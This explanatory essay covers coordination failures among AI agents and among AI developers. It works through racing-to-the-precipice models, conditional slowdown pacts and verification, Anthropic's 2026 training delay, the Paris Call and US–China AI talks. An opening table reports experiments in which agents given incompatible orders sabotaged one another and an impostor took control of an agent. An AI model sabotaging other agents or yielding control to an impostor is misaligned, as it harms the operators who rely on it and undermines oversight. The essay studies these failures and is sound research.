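| Private information makes it harder to agree | Simulated people with a common aim | That firms with opposed interests do worse |
| Incompatible orders can lead to sabotage | Copies of one model on one developer's machines | That agents of separate firms would fight in the same way |
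| An impostor can take control of an agent | Live agents with two owners in one research project | That the same trick works against a company's normal security |
| Limits, permissions and facts get lost in handovers | Simulated workflows inside one company | That handovers between companies fail in the same ways |
| Teams can be less ethical than single agents | Simulated firms, each with one operator | That dealings between such firms make this better or worse |

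There is less evidence for the remedies. Rechecking a spending limit is simple enough that a company can test it on its own systems. People have long used shared definitions, signed records and cooling-off periods in their dealings with each other, but none of these experiments tried them between different organisations' agents. In a direct test, at least two organisations would build their agents separately, keep their instructions and logs private, and trade something that each would mind losing. They would use the shared safeguards in only some of the rounds, so that the results could be compared.

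## Coordination among the organisations that develop AI

Two firms racing to build the most powerful AI may believe that only one can win, unlike trading partners, who can both gain. Each firm then has a reason to skimp on safety in case the other does. AI development involves more than two companies, though people often describe it as a race of this kind.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

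A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and winning is worth s more than losing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These two effects cancel out when s is 0.5.

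The chance of disaster is therefore 50%, and each team gets 0.25 on average. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have got 0.5, but either team could have gained more by choosing less safety while the other stayed completely safe.

### Adding more teams

With five teams, cutting safety by 0.01 still adds about 0.01 to a team's chance of winning. But the team now loses only 0.002, because it would otherwise have won only a fifth of the time. The balance moves to s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For n teams, s is µ/(en), capped at 1.

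The table applies the paper's formulas to two and five teams, with e at 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader can be careful without being overtaken only if it is well ahead of the second team. Adding more teams usually narrows that gap, which increases the danger.

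The exception, in the middle row, is that adding teams makes a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ at 10 and two teams, a disaster is possible only if both have a capability below 2, which happens 4% of the time, and the average risk is then a third. With five teams, a disaster is possible only if all five have a capability below 5, which happens 3% of the time, and the average risk is then a sixth.

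This exception is a poor argument for having more developers. It applies only when teams know little about one another, and Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can cause one too, each extra team is another source of danger.

### When developers would rather rush

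Han and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, developers race over many rounds, strategies with higher payoffs spread, and ignoring safety makes a developer faster. In the version of the model in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a developer that works 1.5 times as fast as its rival also takes 60% of the market during the race.

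A stripped-down version shows what depends on the number of developers. Suppose that rushing makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, that a prize is worth 1.5 times as much if it arrives that much faster, and that a rushing winner loses everything with probability p. If all n developers are careful, each gets 1/n of the prize on average. If all rush, each gets 1.5 × (1 − p)/n, which is less only when p is above 33%. A developer that rushes alone takes the whole prize and gets 1.5 × (1 − p). Careful developers therefore have no reason to break ranks only if

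p > 1 − 1/(1.5n)

That is 67% for two developers and 89% for six. Below 33%, all the developers do better by rushing, and a rule against it makes them worse off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) similarly reports that punishing every unsafe developer can lower welfare in some short races. But the 33% limit counts only what developers gain and lose. People who would suffer in a disaster without sharing the prize would want a much lower limit.

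If p is between 33% and the upper threshold, developers would all like an agreement to be careful, but each would gain by breaking it, so they need some form of enforcement. Above the upper threshold, each will be careful if it expects the others to be, so trust is enough. If p is 75%, two developers need only trust each other, but six need enforcement.

The risk of detection can keep developers careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that an unsafe developer is found out and nobody adopts its products. In the simplified version, suppose that a developer that is found out loses the prize, and that p is 50%. Two developers will stay careful if the chance of detection is above 33%, but six will only if it is above 78%.

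Han and colleagues mostly analyse races between pairs of developers drawn from a larger population, so their main results do not describe a six-way race. None of these calculations shows how people would behave. Some laboratory evidence on behaviour comes from the minimum-effort game, in which pairs that stayed together usually reached the best outcome, while groups of 14 to 16 never did.

### "We will slow down if the others do"

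A developer can promise to slow down only if the others do too. This protects it from being the only one to slow down, but if every developer waits for the others to go first, none of them will slow down.

Suppose everyone does start, each party independently complies with probability 0.9, and the agreement holds only if all of them comply. It then holds 81% of the time with two parties and 53% with six. For a six-party agreement to hold 81% of the time, each party would have to comply about 96.5% of the time.

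The agreement could instead survive a few defections. If it needs only five of the six parties, it holds 89% of the time, and if it needs only four, it holds 98% of the time. These figures assume that parties defect independently, but news of a breakthrough abroad might make several leave at once.

A lower threshold also gives each party more reason to leave because, as in the volunteer's dilemma, it can hope that the others will do enough without it. If all six are needed, one party's compliance decides the outcome whenever the other five comply, which happens 59% of the time. If five are enough, its compliance decides the outcome only when exactly four of the others comply, which happens 33% of the time.

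If only some developers agree to slow down, they can do so only for a limited time before others overtake them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a company that slows down alone has a few months at most before it falls behind. All the American companies together could delay for 6 to 12 months, and any longer delay would require China to take part.

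Verification makes promises easier to believe but can also produce false alarms. Suppose inspectors check every party once a month and wrongly report a breach in 2% of their checks on honest parties. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 38% with two honest parties and 77% with six. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not last, so agreements should require an investigation before anyone speeds up again.

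The effect of inspections also depends on what inspectors publish. In the race model, learning about rivals' capabilities usually raises the danger, but the model doesn't cover learning about their precautions. Inspectors could confirm that a company is keeping its promises without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

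### Anthropic's delay

Outsiders can find it hard to tell why a developer keeps racing. It may be willing to slow down but unable to rely on the others to slow down too, which would be a coordination failure. It may instead want to win whatever the others do, or think the danger is small.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

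The delay may slow AI progress very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research would continue during it. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project expects that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation.

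Amodei argues against stopping altogether because AI will bring great benefits, he believes companies can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company trying to lead also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

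A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Amodei with an example. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast but only 60% when a rival does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every developer can reason this way. If six companies each believe they are the safest, all six keep racing, even though at least five are wrong.

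Anthropic delayed without waiting for anyone else, so the delay is not itself a coordination failure. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September for safety work, and that this hurt its competitive position. So competition has not prevented companies from slowing down briefly on their own.

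Much of the dispute between Amodei and his critics is about the size of the risk, a disagreement that better coordination wouldn't settle. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years.

But the need to coordinate probably does limit how far companies will slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure not to slow down alone. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Amodei wants an exemption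 from American antitrust law so that companies can coordinate.

These companies therefore know that the others say they are willing, but they still have no common rule. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants limits on how smart AI can get relative to people, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Companies could adopt both rules, but if each follows only its own, none can count on the others to slow down at the same time.

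### The Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, states that no country or company can manage all the risks alone. Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

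Google and Meta had both signed a voluntary White House accord six weeks earlier, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), so their absence from the Paris text alone doesn't show that they reject shared safety commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Google and Meta may have objected to something specific in the Paris text, or preferred to deal with their own government.

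The Paris Call is also weak evidence about whether developers can coordinate on slowing down, because a signer could keep every promise in it without doing so.

Organisations can also coordinate to develop AI faster. On 3 December, Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported an agreement meant to "win the AI race". In the race model, merging teams usually reduces the danger. But if none of the eight groups could have competed alone, their agreement may add a team to the race rather than reduce the number of teams.

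### The United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November, the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

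A hotline can help even bitter rivals, since neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. It reduces miscoordination but gives neither side a reason to slow down, and their aims conflict there because each would rather lead than follow. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. The talks so far can't show which approach would work, because neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does.

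If they reached such a deal, its chances of holding would depend on how much control each government has over its own companies. Suppose each country has three developers. If all six have to comply voluntarily, and each does so with probability 0.9, the deal holds 53% of the time. If each government can compel its companies, only the two governments have to comply, and with the same probability for each, the deal holds 81% of the time.
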